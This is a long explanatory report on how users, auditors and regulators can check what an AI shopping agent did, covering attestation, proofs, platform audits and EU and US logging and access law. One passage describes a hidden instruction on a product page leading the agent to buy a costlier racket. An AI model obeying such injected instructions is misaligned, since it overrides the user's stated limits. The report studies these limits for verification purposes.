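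Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain how this works on one family of server processors. When a protected program starts, a separate security processor on the chip hashes the program's initial state and signs the hash with a key derived from secrets built into the chip during manufacture. The racket buyer, or more likely an auditor, checks that the signature traces back to AMD and compares the hash with that of the operator's published harness. If the two match, the machine loaded that harness.

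The same approach now covers the graphics processors that run large models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a set-up in which the main processor and the graphics processor each supply a signed report, and the connection between them is encrypted. To prove which model is running, the sealed program must also hash the weights when it loads them, because the hash taken at the start covers only the initial program.

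Attestation is evidence of a program's identity. Asad and colleagues write that it "proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct". A harness that places orders twice because of a bug would still produce a valid report.

The auditor also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, including its factories, its keys and the software on its security processor. Asad and colleagues, who work for a company that specializes in this technology, say it replaces trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one. But researchers extracted the secret behind the signatures from an early generation of these chips and could then forge reports. Other attacks infer secrets from timing or patterns in memory use. Manufacturers have fixed several such flaws, but older machines remain in service.

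Physical access is a more basic weakness. Someone who has the machine and special equipment can tamper with the connection to its memory, and researchers have demonstrated this on current designs. Manufacturers generally exclude such attacks from their guarantees. *PAL*M* (2026), which extends attestation to properties of generative models, also excludes them. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a partial defence, in which an organization vouches for particular machines in addition to the manufacturer's signature.

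Who owns the data centre therefore matters to the buyer. If the operator rents sealed machines from a cloud company, it would need that company's help to attack them. If the operator runs its own data centre, the party she suspects has physical access to the machines, so the attestation is much weaker evidence.

### What the proofs leave out

The operator could give the racket buyer a zero-knowledge proof that the total was under her limit, a second proof that the advertised model wrote the order for racket-5512, and an attestation that the published harness was running. All three could be valid even if the order did not match what she wanted.

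The proof about the model covers only the arithmetic, showing that certain weights and a certain prompt lead to certain words. It would still verify if the model misread "nothing flimsy" as "not the cheapest". It would also verify if the prompt included a product page with a hidden instruction to buy the $229 racket and the model obeyed, because the instruction would be part of the proved calculation and obeying it would be correct output.

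The proof also doesn't cover where the prompt came from. Song explicitly excludes the truth of results from outside tools, such as a price returned by a shop's website. If a dishonest harness gave the model a false price, the provider could still honestly prove the model's reply to it. The harness could also place a different order after the model replies.

The operator could also take actions without proving anything about them. For example, it could run a second copy of the agent on an ordinary server and use it to buy the $120 bag. The proofs about the logged order would be the same whether or not this happened, as in Zhao's two histories with the same log.

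Sealed hardware can narrow this gap. If the buyer's shop account accepted only orders signed with a key that never left the sealed harness, every order on that account would have to come from the published program. This would give the auditor a nearly complete record, though only for that account, and the shop would have to cooperate.

An auditor can also obtain evidence of what the shop said. *TessPay* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes holding a payment in escrow until the agent supplies evidence that it completed the task. One accepted form of evidence comes from TLS Notary, a method in which an outside party takes part in the encrypted connection to a website so that the agent can later prove what the site sent. This could prove which delivery date the shop displayed at checkout. The shop does not need to help, but the outside party must not be colluding with whoever runs the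 agent.

### What voting systems can do

Election researchers have solved a related problem under stricter conditions. A voter wants to know that a machine handled her vote correctly, but the vote must stay secret. She must not be able to prove how she voted, even to someone who would pay her for that proof. In an end-to-end verifiable election, people can check that each vote was cast as intended, recorded as cast and counted as recorded. One common design uses the same tools as the price proof.

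To let a voter check that her vote was cast as intended, the machine encrypts the vote and prints a short code, a hash that commits the machine to the encrypted ballot. The voter can then cast the ballot or challenge it. If she challenges it, the machine has to reveal the random data it used in the encryption, and she can confirm on another device that the ballot contained her choice. That ballot is no longer secret, so she discards it and votes again. The machine has to commit to each ballot before the voter reveals whether she will challenge it. If the machine altered 100 ballots and voters challenged one in 20 at random, its chance of escaping detection would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

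The voter later checks that the system recorded her vote as cast by looking for her code in a public list of all the encrypted ballots. If the code is missing, she can use the printed copy as evidence for a complaint.

Anyone can check the count. Officials add up the encrypted votes without decrypting them, much as the regulator subtracted one hidden price from another. Several trustees, each holding part of a key, then decrypt only the total and publish a zero-knowledge proof that they decrypted it correctly. A further proof for each ballot shows that it contains a permitted vote, so nobody can submit a ballot that counts as 50 votes.

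Splitting the key protects secrecy, but losing one part can make the result impossible to decrypt. This happened in the International Association for Cryptologic Research's 2025 leadership election, which used a system of this type called Helios. One of three trustees lost a key, and the association had to repeat the election.

The second check carries over to agents most easily. An operator could give the racket buyer a code for her mandate and for each logged action, and she could look the codes up in a witnessed log. The idea behind the challenge could also be used before she signs a mandate. A program from a different company could display the limits the mandate contains, which would expose an operator's app that showed her $300 but encoded $350. This is simpler than in an election, because the mandate isn't secret from her and she doesn't have to discard it after looking. She also has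 no reason to avoid a receipt that proves what she chose, since she would want one in a dispute.

The first and third checks are harder to apply to agents. A voter picks from a printed list, so the encoded vote can match her intention exactly, but an instruction like "nothing flimsy" has no exact encoding. People also agree on how to add up votes, but not on how to choose the right racket based on an instruction.

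An election also has a closed set of events. Officials can compare the number of people who signed in to vote with the number of ballots, but a shopping errand has no such total to check against.

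## What can outsiders find out by testing a system instead of reading its logs?

Most of the methods described so far need help from someone who holds a record or a key, such as the operator, the shop or a chip maker. An outsider without that help can still use the system as a customer and watch what it does.

Suppose a consumer group wants to know whether a shopping agent follows the request "don't sign me up for marketing emails". The group opens 400 accounts, each with a new email address, and has the agent order the same cheap racket through each one. It adds the request to the instructions for 200 accounts chosen at random and leaves it out for the other 200, the control group. A month later, 60 addresses in the control group have received marketing emails, compared with 12 in the other group.

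The request therefore lowered the rate by 24 percentage points, from 30% to 6%. The remaining 6% is a failure rate, because those users asked for no marketing at all. If the control group's rate had also been 6%, the request would have made no difference, and testers who checked only the accounts that made the request would have missed this. Such a test examines the live service, whereas benchmarks measure agents' violation rates in simulated shops.

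Researchers have mostly used this method on video feeds and advertising, where people also state preferences and rarely see what happens to them.

### Cloned accounts on TikTok

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether TikTok's "Not Interested" button works. They used sock puppets, which are test accounts that follow a script. To make the comparison fair, they recorded what one account had watched and replayed that record to TikTok's servers from new accounts, so that the new accounts all started with the same watch history.

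In one experiment, researchers made six clones of an account that had watched cooking videos. Two clones kept watching cooking videos, two skipped every video, and two watched each cooking video and then pressed "Not Interested". Each clone scrolled through 200 videos, for a total of 400 per behaviour.

| What the accounts did | Cooking videos out of 400 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept watching cooking videos | 122 | 30.5% |
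| Skipped everything | 64 | 16% |
| Pressed "Not Interested" | 19 | 4.75% |

Skipping lowered the share by 14.5 points. Some of that could be luck, since TikTok's choice of videos is partly random. The standard error estimates how much the difference would vary if someone repeated the experiment. For two shares p₁ and p₂, each measured on n videos, it is:

```
SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )
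   = √( 0.305 × 0.695/400 + 0.16 × 0.84/400 )
   ≈ 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points
```

The true difference is probably within about two standard errors of the measured one, so between 8.7 and 20.3 points. With only 40 videos for each behaviour, the range would be −4 to 33 points, and a tester couldn't tell whether skipping had any effect. Detecting smaller effects takes far more data: a tester would need about 3,200 videos in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 10% to 8%.

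Even these figures are too optimistic, because the formula treats the 400 videos as independent. They came from only two accounts, and a feed that drifts towards cooking tends to stay there. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of videos per account and ρ is how strongly videos in the same feed resemble each other. If ρ were just 0.05, the 400 videos would provide as much information as about 37 independent ones. The effect of skipping would then be uncertain, but the button's 25.75-point effect would still be clear.

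More accounts are a better remedy than more videos per account. Kaplan and colleagues then repeated the comparison of the button with skipping in 15 runs with fresh accounts, five each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. The button worked significantly better than skipping in ten runs and about as well in the other five.

They also tested what happened when an account stopped objecting and started watching the topic again. The topic came back in 11 of the 15 runs after skipping, and in five after "Not Interested". A platform could defend this as respecting a change of mind, but someone who pressed the button to get away from betting videos and then watched a few in a weak moment would probably disagree.

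### Why two identical accounts see different things

Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, measured how much TikTok feeds differ without any difference in user behaviour. They ran two accounts at the same time with identical settings and behaviour, and compared the hashtags on the videos each received. The average similarity was only 10%. A tester who expressed a preference on only one account would therefore see two very different feeds even if the preference had no effect.

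The same researchers spent about nine person-months trying to reproduce older TikTok audits. The earlier studies had found that following a creator influenced the feed most, but in early 2025 watching a video for longer had the strongest influence. The platform, its content and the test methods had all changed, so an audit's results may not hold for long.

Afterwards they requested the data TikTok held on their accounts. The viewing history matched almost exactly, but most of the likes and follows were missing. The same was true of ordinary accounts that used only the website. A tester who pressed "like" on the website may have been testing a signal that TikTok never recorded.

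### Mozilla's study of YouTube's buttons

Tests with volunteers can be more realistic than tests with scripted accounts. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) describes the largest study of this kind, run by Mozilla, the non-profit organization behind the Firefox browser. Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, 22,722 people took part between December 2021 and June 2022, and 6,147 of them rejected at least one video. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since YouTube may have changed its system.

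The extension randomly assigned each person to one of five groups. In four of them, pressing the button sent YouTube feedback, with a different kind for each group. In the control group, the button looked the same but sent nothing. This placebo is the best part of the design because people who reject videos may use YouTube differently from those who don't, and it let Mozilla compare people who had all pressed the button.

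Research assistants then judged 44,434 pairs, each made up of a rejected video and one that YouTube recommended later. A pair counted as a bad recommendation if the videos were too similar. Tubefilter (2022) gives the rate of bad recommendations for each group, and Mozilla gives the share that each kind of feedback prevented.

| Feedback sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|
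| None (control group) | 39% | |
| "Not interested" | 35% | 11% |
| "Dislike" | 35% | 12% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 28% | 29% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 22% | 43% |

The last column compares each group with the control group. For "Don't recommend channel", (39 − 22) / 39 is about 0.44, which matches Mozilla's 43% apart from rounding.

Mozilla calculated the rates as shares of video pairs, not shares of participants as Tubefilter describes them. The rates are much higher than a typical viewer's, because the assistants mostly judged pairs that a computer model had selected. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* estimates that only about 2.3% of all pairs in the control group were bad. The comparison between groups is more reliable than any single rate.

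YouTube objected that its controls are not meant to filter out whole topics or viewpoints. Mozilla partly concedes this in its description of its method, where it says that one click need not suppress a topic forever and that a person may later watch similar videos. But it argues that the controls should work for avoiding unwanted recommendations, because YouTube offers people no other tools for doing so. Later viewing could explain some of the bad recommendations that remained, but it can't easily explain the differences between groups, because Mozilla assigned people to the groups at random.

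The objection is weaker for "Don't recommend channel", which is close to a precise instruction. In the control group, about 0.4% of later recommendations came from the rejected channel. The button reduced this to 0.1%, though most people would expect zero. But Mozilla could not rule out that some participants had gone back to the channel on their own.

### Meta's tests of its own controls

An operator can run much larger experiments than outsiders can. Instagram lets people add an interest, such as painting, or remove one, such as reality TV. *CLEAR* (2026), by Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues at Meta, which owns Instagram, reports that the average person received a matching video on the same day for 79.6% of the interests they added.

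Many of the users counted in that figure would have seen a matching video without the control. For a random group of users, Meta switched off the parts of the system that act on added interests, and delivery fell by only 33.5 percentage points. The two figures rest on slightly different definitions, but they suggest that the control accounts for less than half of the 79.6%. A user who adds "painting" and soon sees a painting video can't tell whether the control caused it.

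The main result on removed interests is that they reappeared 11.8% less often with a stronger filter than with the existing one. Because this figure is relative, users can't tell from it how often a topic they removed comes back. Outside testers could measure that instead.

### Privacy opt-outs

Some preferences are simple enough that a program can test whether thousands of websites follow them. Global Privacy Control (GPC) is a browser setting that adds the line `Sec-GPC: 1` to every request the browser sends. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) requires the businesses it covers to treat this line as an instruction not to sell or share the visitor's data.

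Aziz and Wilson (2026), in *One String to Rule Them All*, visited 7,896 popular websites from Californian internet addresses between August and November 2025. They made one round of visits without opting out and three using different opt-out methods. Some websites have a standard interface where advertisers can look up a visitor's choice. With GPC switched on, 610 of the 1,310 sites with the older interface (46.6%) registered the opt-out, as did 515 of the 1,092 with the newer one (47.2%). An earlier study found a rate of 15% for the newer interface in April 2024, which suggests progress, although the samples differ.

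A site can register a choice without acting on it. Aziz and Wilson also counted tracking pixels, invisible images that report a visit to another company. Depending on how the researchers opted out, 5% to 7% of sites stopped loading these pixels, 57% to 64% loaded fewer, and 29% to 38% loaded as many as before or more. Of the advertisers, 82.7% received no message about the choice in either standard format. Opting out through a website's own consent tool worked better than using the browser signal.

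A website could object that it may lawfully keep sending data to service providers, companies whose contracts forbid them to use the data for their own purposes. Aziz and Wilson tried to allow for this by counting only companies that websites publicly list as sellers of their advertising space. They accept that this isn't conclusive, because the contracts are private. A pixel that still loads after an opt-out is therefore a reason to investigate but not proof of a violation.

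*PrivAudit* (2026) cites another audit, in which researchers completed the whole opt-out process on 330 websites and nearly 30% of the requests failed. *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent* (2025) found 64 US bank websites that respected GPC, while 1,454 banks allowed other companies' cookies on their sites. Much of the data that banks hold falls under a federal law instead of the CCPA, so a bank that ignores GPC may not be breaking the law.

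California's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, has begun to fine companies over these failures. Its *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026) announced a settlement of claims that Hertz had failed to process opt-out signals. Hertz must now test every quarter whether opt-outs work on different browsers and mobile devices. It must also publish how many opt-out requests arrive through browser signals. CalPrivacy also ordered the clothing retailer Filson to pay $217,987 and to stop sharing data from visitors' devices with advertising companies until it can certify that it complies.

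A test can produce direct evidence, as it did in the $910,986 settlement with the vehicle maker Polaris. *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement* (De La Torre, 2026) reports that the regulator clicked "Decline All" on the company's website and saw, without needing the company's logs, that the click itself triggered a Meta tracking pixel. The announcement of the Hertz and Filson decisions credits two of CalPrivacy's own research technologists and doesn't mention any academic audit.

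Automated checks will probably matter more from January 2027, when another California law will require browsers to offer an opt-out signal. On 4 December 2026, CalPrivacy (2026) opened public comment on proposed rules for these signals.

Data brokers, companies that trade in personal data, are harder to test than websites because outsiders can't see a broker's database the way they can see a website's pixels in their own browser. A tester could plant a unique email address with a broker, opt out and wait to see who writes to it, but receiving no email would prove little. Enforcement has so far dealt with more visible faults. Law360's *Calif. Agency Reveals 1st Privacy Action Against Data Broker* reports a settlement with an Iowa broker that had allegedly failed to register and demanded unnecessary information from people who wanted to opt out.

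### From averages to one person's case

In the marketing-email example, 6% of the accounts that objected still received advertising. If the racket buyer made the same request and advertising arrived, she would learn that such failures happen, but not whether her agent had ticked a box at checkout or the shop had added her address without asking. For that, she would need a record of her own order. If no advertising arrived, she couldn't conclude that the agent had obeyed her either, since 70% of the control group received none.

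A test shows more about what happened to individual users when a system treats everyone alike. If a website button runs the same code for every visitor, one observed failure is good evidence of what happened to others who pressed it. A personalized feed or a language model may behave differently each time, so the tester can only estimate how often it fails.

A platform may also treat test accounts differently from real ones. TikTok banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' accounts towards the end of their audit and 15 more after it, and in Italy it banned accounts so quickly that they had to give up there. They suspect that faulty proxy servers, which placed some accounts in the wrong country, led TikTok to detect them. Platforms have good reasons to remove automated accounts, since spammers and propagandists also use them. But an operator that can recognize a tester could also behave better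 during the test.

Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that their accounts didn't behave like real people. The accounts focused on one topic, never liked or shared anything, and rejected videos more persistently than most users would. The researchers therefore don't claim that real users would see effects of the same size. They add that a button can have a statistically significant effect and still disappoint its users.

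Data from volunteers avoids the problem of artificial behaviour, but people who install a research extension may not be typical users. Most donated data also comes from people using a system as they normally would, so it contains no controlled comparison. Mozilla created one by randomizing what its button did.

### Permission to test

Platforms' terms of service often forbid fake accounts and automated access, which this research relies on. Kaplan and colleagues also had to get past the TikTok app's encryption protections to see which videos it received. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* asks lawmakers to legally protect public-interest researchers.

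EU copyright law offers researchers some help. *PETLP* (2025) argues that platforms may take proportionate security measures, such as limiting how fast a program can collect pages, but that a blanket ban on automated access by researchers would probably go further than the law allows. This argument is about copying content for research and doesn't establish a right to open fake accounts.

Researchers can also get data from very large online platforms and search engines under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act. The right to access data that is already public has applied since 2023. For non-public data, researchers must apply, and their research must concern systemic risks in the EU. The detailed rules date from July 2025, and the request portal opened that autumn. According to *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), applicants undergo independent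 vetting, disclose their funding and conflicts of interest, and describe how they will handle the data. National regulators oversee the process.

In practice, researchers' access to platform data has been uneven. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes opaque vetting, unexplained rejections and delays of weeks or months, even for public data. Platforms also decide which formats and account types to include, so researchers may not receive what users see. According to *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), X gives researchers free access only in the cases the Act specifies. Funding is another obstacle, because researchers often need a grant to get through the data application but can't win one without already having data.

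A list of public posts wouldn't show whether a button works, because testing that requires comparing people who pressed it with people who didn't. Non-public data could be more useful, since a researcher might ask for the results of a platform's internal experiments, such as Meta's tests of added interests. But *Puppets or partners?* (2026) points out that the rules leave open which categories of data a platform must provide, and that researchers may not know enough about what a platform holds to request it precisely. Article 40 also covers only the largest services, so it wouldn't help someone test a small company's shopping agent.

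## What does the law require to be recorded, and who may see it?

The racket buyer cannot learn from an outside test what happened to her own order. To find out, she needs one law that requires somebody to keep a record of the order and another that lets her see that record. The EU has both kinds of law, but they were written for different people.

### What the AI Act requires a system to record

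The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Its logging duties apply only to systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, which the European Commission's *Article 12* reproduces, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events have to be relevant to one of three purposes:

- spotting situations in which the system may endanger people's health, safety or rights, or has changed substantially
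- helping the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to monitor it after release
- helping the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to monitor how it operates

The listed purposes don't include checking whether the system followed an instruction, though a log kept for the third purpose might allow it. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognize faces in a crowd. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

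For every other high-risk system, Article 12 leaves the details open. Zhao points out that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent. Two providers might both comply even though only one recorded the recipient of each email. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a full log of inputs, outputs and tool calls isn't enough when people and AI share the work, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody carried out.

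### When an agent counts as high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. Annex I of the Act covers products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. AI that is one of these products, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the law requires an outside body to assess the product. A shopping agent doesn't meet these conditions. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, explains that a system intended solely for user assistance, automation or convenience has no safety function.

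Annex III lists sensitive uses, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Buying a racket or applying for a loan on a user's behalf is not on the list, although the lender's program that scores the loan application is high-risk.

An agent that sorts its user's private email is outside the list too. But if a company uses the same agent to filter job applications in a recruiter's inbox, that task is on the list. Narrow or preparatory work, such as filing attachments into folders, is exempt unless the system profiles people. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its reasoning, and authorities can ask for the document.

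Under Article 25, a business that repurposes a general-purpose agent for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties, including logging, even though it may have little control over the harness that writes the log.

None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the standards and the national authorities were late, so the amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

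Older systems may be exempt for longer. If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of a recruitment system in November 2027, it can go on selling that system without Article 12 logging until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An operator that keeps replacing its agent's language model would probably find it hard to argue that the design hadn't changed, but the amendment doesn't address that case.

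The amendment lists agentic AI among the codes that testing bodies use to describe which systems they are competent to assess, but this code doesn't make agents high-risk.

### Who keeps the logs, and who may inspect them

Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control. Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* puts the same duty on the deployer. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records they already keep under financial law.

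Even if the racket buyer's agent were high-risk, she would not be a deployer, because the Act's definition excludes anyone who uses a system for a personal, non-professional activity. CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) repeats that definition. The duty would rest with the provider alone, normally the operator.

Logs must be kept for at least six months, but under data protection law a company may not keep personal data for longer than it needs to. *AI logging under the EU AI Act*, from datenschutz notizen, calls the six-month minimum a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. An operator that deleted its logs after exactly six months could therefore be obeying both laws, even though an EU shopper's legal guarantee on a racket lasts two years.

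Authorities have the strongest access. A provider must give them a high-risk system's logs on a reasoned request, and deployers must cooperate with their investigations. Under the amended Article 77, a public body that protects fundamental rights, such as one dealing with discrimination, can obtain information and documents kept under the Act. The body requests this material from the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, which gets it from the provider or deployer if necessary.

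The AI Office, part of the European Commission, now supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. That could include a shopping agent from one of the big AI developers, whether or not the agent is high-risk. The office may order a company to explain its system and to preserve any data needed to judge whether it complied with the Act. Its inspectors can enter business premises and copy and seal records.

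A user can complain to the office, which may act on her complaint, but its powers wouldn't help her much in getting a refund. An ordinary shopping agent has few duties under the Act, mainly to make clear that people are dealing with AI and to avoid prohibited practices such as harmful manipulation, and overspending by $20 breaches neither. The office may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so even if it had a copy of her agent's log, it might not be free to give it to her for a contract dispute.

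### Explanations for people affected by a decision

Article 86 of the AI Act lets a person about whom a deployer has made a decision demand a clear explanation of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision, but not the log. The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems used in critical infrastructure are exempt.

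The postponement makes the starting date of this right unclear. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is elsewhere in the Act, so on its face the right has applied since 2 August 2026. But the provisions that classify systems as high-risk are in Section 1 and don't apply until December 2027. A rejected job applicant could argue that Annex III already identifies the systems concerned, while the employer could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. The employer's reading is simpler, but it would leave Article 86 in force with nothing to apply to until then.

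Article 26(11) requires that people be told when a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. This duty is clearly postponed because it falls within those sections. Until it applies, some people who might ask for an explanation won't know they have a reason to.

### The unfinished logging standards

Technical standards are meant to supply the details that Article 12 omits. CEN and CENELEC write the European ones. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 as the technical foundation for logging, and the European prEN 18229-1 as the link between that foundation and the AI Act.

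Neither standard was final when last recorded. Records cited by Zhao show that ISO/IEC 24970 had been at stage 50.20, the ballot on the final draft, since 28 August 2026, and that prEN 18229-1 was "Under Approval" on 29 September. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an official Luxembourg data sheet from July, lists both as under development, although a related standard on quality management had already been published. The catalogue entry for CEN and CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) gives 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition.

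The approval process may also leave known faults in a standard until its next version. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that an AI standard can skip its formal vote if the earlier consultation goes well. The drafters then address comments from that consultation in the next version.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that after a standard is published, the Commission reviews it against the Act. If the Commission accepts the standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow the standard can presume they meet the corresponding legal requirements.

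The May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1 is aimed mainly at organizations that place AI systems on the market. Its contents list groups the events to log under headings that follow Article 12: hazardous situations, substantial modifications, monitoring after release, and support for deployers. No heading covers a user's need to check that her instruction was followed. ISO/IEC 24970 is designed for use with a risk management system. A log designed this way would include a user's price limit if the provider had identified overspending as a risk, but a provider thinking about injuries and discrimination might not have done so.

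### Asking for a copy under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is more useful to the racket buyer than the AI Act. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, whether or not the company has made a decision about them. If the buyer lived in Dublin, the record of what she typed and what her agent ordered in her name would be personal data. The operator would have a month to reply, or up to three if the request was complex, and normally couldn't charge for the first copy.

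A user who requests her personal data under Article 15 of the GDPR doesn't have to give a reason. In *FT v DW* (C-307/22), a German patient wanted his dental records because he suspected a mistake in his treatment. The EU Court of Justice held in 2023 that he was entitled to a free first copy even though his purpose had nothing to do with data protection. By the same reasoning, a user could ask for her agent's records to prepare a claim against its operator. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus package of November 2025 proposed letting companies refuse requests that abuse the right for purposes other than protecting one's data, which could make this use of Article 15 harder.

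The right also covers who received the data. In *Österreichische Post* (C-154/21), the court held that a person can normally learn which companies received her data, rather than just categories such as "retailers". If the agent had given her details to a second shop when it bought the $120 bag, the operator would have to name that shop, provided it knew.

#### Pankki S and records of who looked

The *Pankki S* ruling (C-579/21) is relevant to actions that leave the data unchanged, such as reading private files. J.M., an employee and customer of the Finnish bank Pankki S, learned that colleagues had looked at his customer data in late 2013. In 2018 he asked the bank who had looked, when and why. The bank explained the purpose but refused to name the staff.

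The court ruled in 2023 that Article 15 covers the dates and purposes of such consultations, which a bank's access logs can show. J.M. was not automatically entitled to the employees' names. Employees who act on their employer's instructions have their own privacy interests, so a company has to name them only if the person needs the names to exercise her rights effectively, and even then it must take the employees' rights into account.

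This suggests that a user of an email agent could ask when the agent opened her messages and why. An operator would find it hard to justify hiding which program opened them, because software has no privacy to protect. However, this is an inference from a case about bank clerks, and an operator could still claim that the details would expose its security measures.

#### What an access request would leave out

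Article 15 gives people access to their data but doesn't require the company to hand over whole documents. In *F.F.* (C-487/21), the court said that a copy must reproduce the data faithfully and intelligibly, which can mean supplying extracts from a document or database when the data would make no sense without them. The buyer should be able to get the line recording the racket order. It is less clear whether she can get the list of rackets that the agent looked at and rejected. The operator could say that the list isn't information about her, and she could answer that it shows what the agent did with her request.

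Article 15 also does not require proof that her copy is unaltered, such as a signature, a checkpoint or a record kept by a second writer. Sending her an altered record would break the law, and she could complain to the data protection authority.

The right of access is of little use if the operator has already deleted the log. The EU's Court of Justice has occasionally read a duty to keep records into that right. In *Rijkeboer* (C-553/07), a case under the GDPR's predecessor, the city of Rotterdam had kept a man's basic data for a long time but records of who had received it for only a year. The court doubted that this was a fair balance, unless longer storage would burden the city excessively. No comparable principle sets how long an operator must keep a record of each step of an agent's run.

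Under the GDPR, whom a person asks for her data also depends on who controls it. A consumer can send her request to the operator, but an employee whose firm supplies the agent would usually have to ask the firm, because the operator only processes the data on the firm's behalf.

### Automated decisions and trade secrets

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes about a person without meaningful human involvement, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such a decision when a contract requires it, when a law allows it, or when the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for a human to step in and can contest the result. Article 15 also gives the person a right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

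*Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) clarified how much information that is. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer, CK, a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. In 2025, the court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the credit agency actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person could not follow them. Telling her how different personal data would have changed the result might be acceptable.

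The agency had claimed trade secret protection. The court ruled that a company making this claim must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the individual's. National law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

It is less clear whether Article 22 covers the racket order. The agent chose the product without human review, and its choice bound the buyer to a contract, which is a legal effect. She could therefore argue that the article applies and that the operator must explain how the agent used her data. The operator would reply that the agent was carrying out her decision to buy a racket, not making a decision about her. That reply seems stronger for a $259 order she requested than it would be if the agent had picked a mortgage for her using inferences about her income and health.

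### Couriers and drivers

The Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, gives people who find work through delivery, taxi and similar apps more rights than the GDPR does. A platform must tell them which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them. If it suspends an account or refuses a payment, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must send a substantiated answer within two weeks. A court hearing a case can order the platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential information.

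Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rights into national law, and a courier's position now depends on whether and how her country has done so. In a country that missed the deadline, she generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

The directive shows that lawmakers can be specific when they have a particular dispute in mind. It sets deadlines for the platform's answers and gives courts access to the platform's evidence. However, a courier's instructions come from the platform's software, while in the racket errand the buyer gives the instructions.

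### California's two kinds of access

California's rules on automated decision-making, issued under the CCPA, the state's privacy law, have a similar focus. They apply when a business uses technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgment in significant decisions, meaning those about lending and other financial services, housing, education, work or health care. The business must notify people beforehand, usually let them opt out, and, on request, explain the system's logic and the outcome in their case, though it needn't disclose trade secrets. Businesses already using such technology must comply by 1 January 2027.

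Since October 2025, a separate California regulation on employment discrimination has required employers to keep data from automated hiring and promotion systems for at least four years, compared with the AI Act's minimum of six months. This requirement, too, serves applicants and the officials who investigate their complaints.

The racket order isn't a significant decision in California. But the CCPA also gives residents a general right to know, so they can request the specific pieces of personal information that a business has collected about them. The business has 45 days to reply and can extend this by another 45. As under the GDPR, a user doesn't have to show that anyone made a decision about her. The CCPA covers only businesses that are above a certain size or hold large amounts of personal data, so a small operator may be exempt. In states without a similar privacy law, she may have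 no general right to a copy.

### Contracts that software makes

Long before language models, US law established that software can make a contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) dates from 1999, and every state except New York has adopted it. It defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing each action. Two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what they did or what terms they agreed to. The federal E-SIGN Act also protects such a contract from being challenged solely because programs formed it, as long as each program's action is legally attributable to the person it binds.

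So the shop could usually hold the racket buyer to an order her agent placed, even at $320, because it had no way of knowing her limit unless the agent had disclosed it. UETA lets an individual undo some mistakes, but only her own mistakes when dealing with someone else's program. If she typed 11 instead of 1 on a shop's website and the site gave her no chance to correct it, she could cancel by acting promptly and returning the goods. The provision doesn't describe a mistake her own agent makes when dealing with the shop's program, though she could still turn to the general law of mistake.

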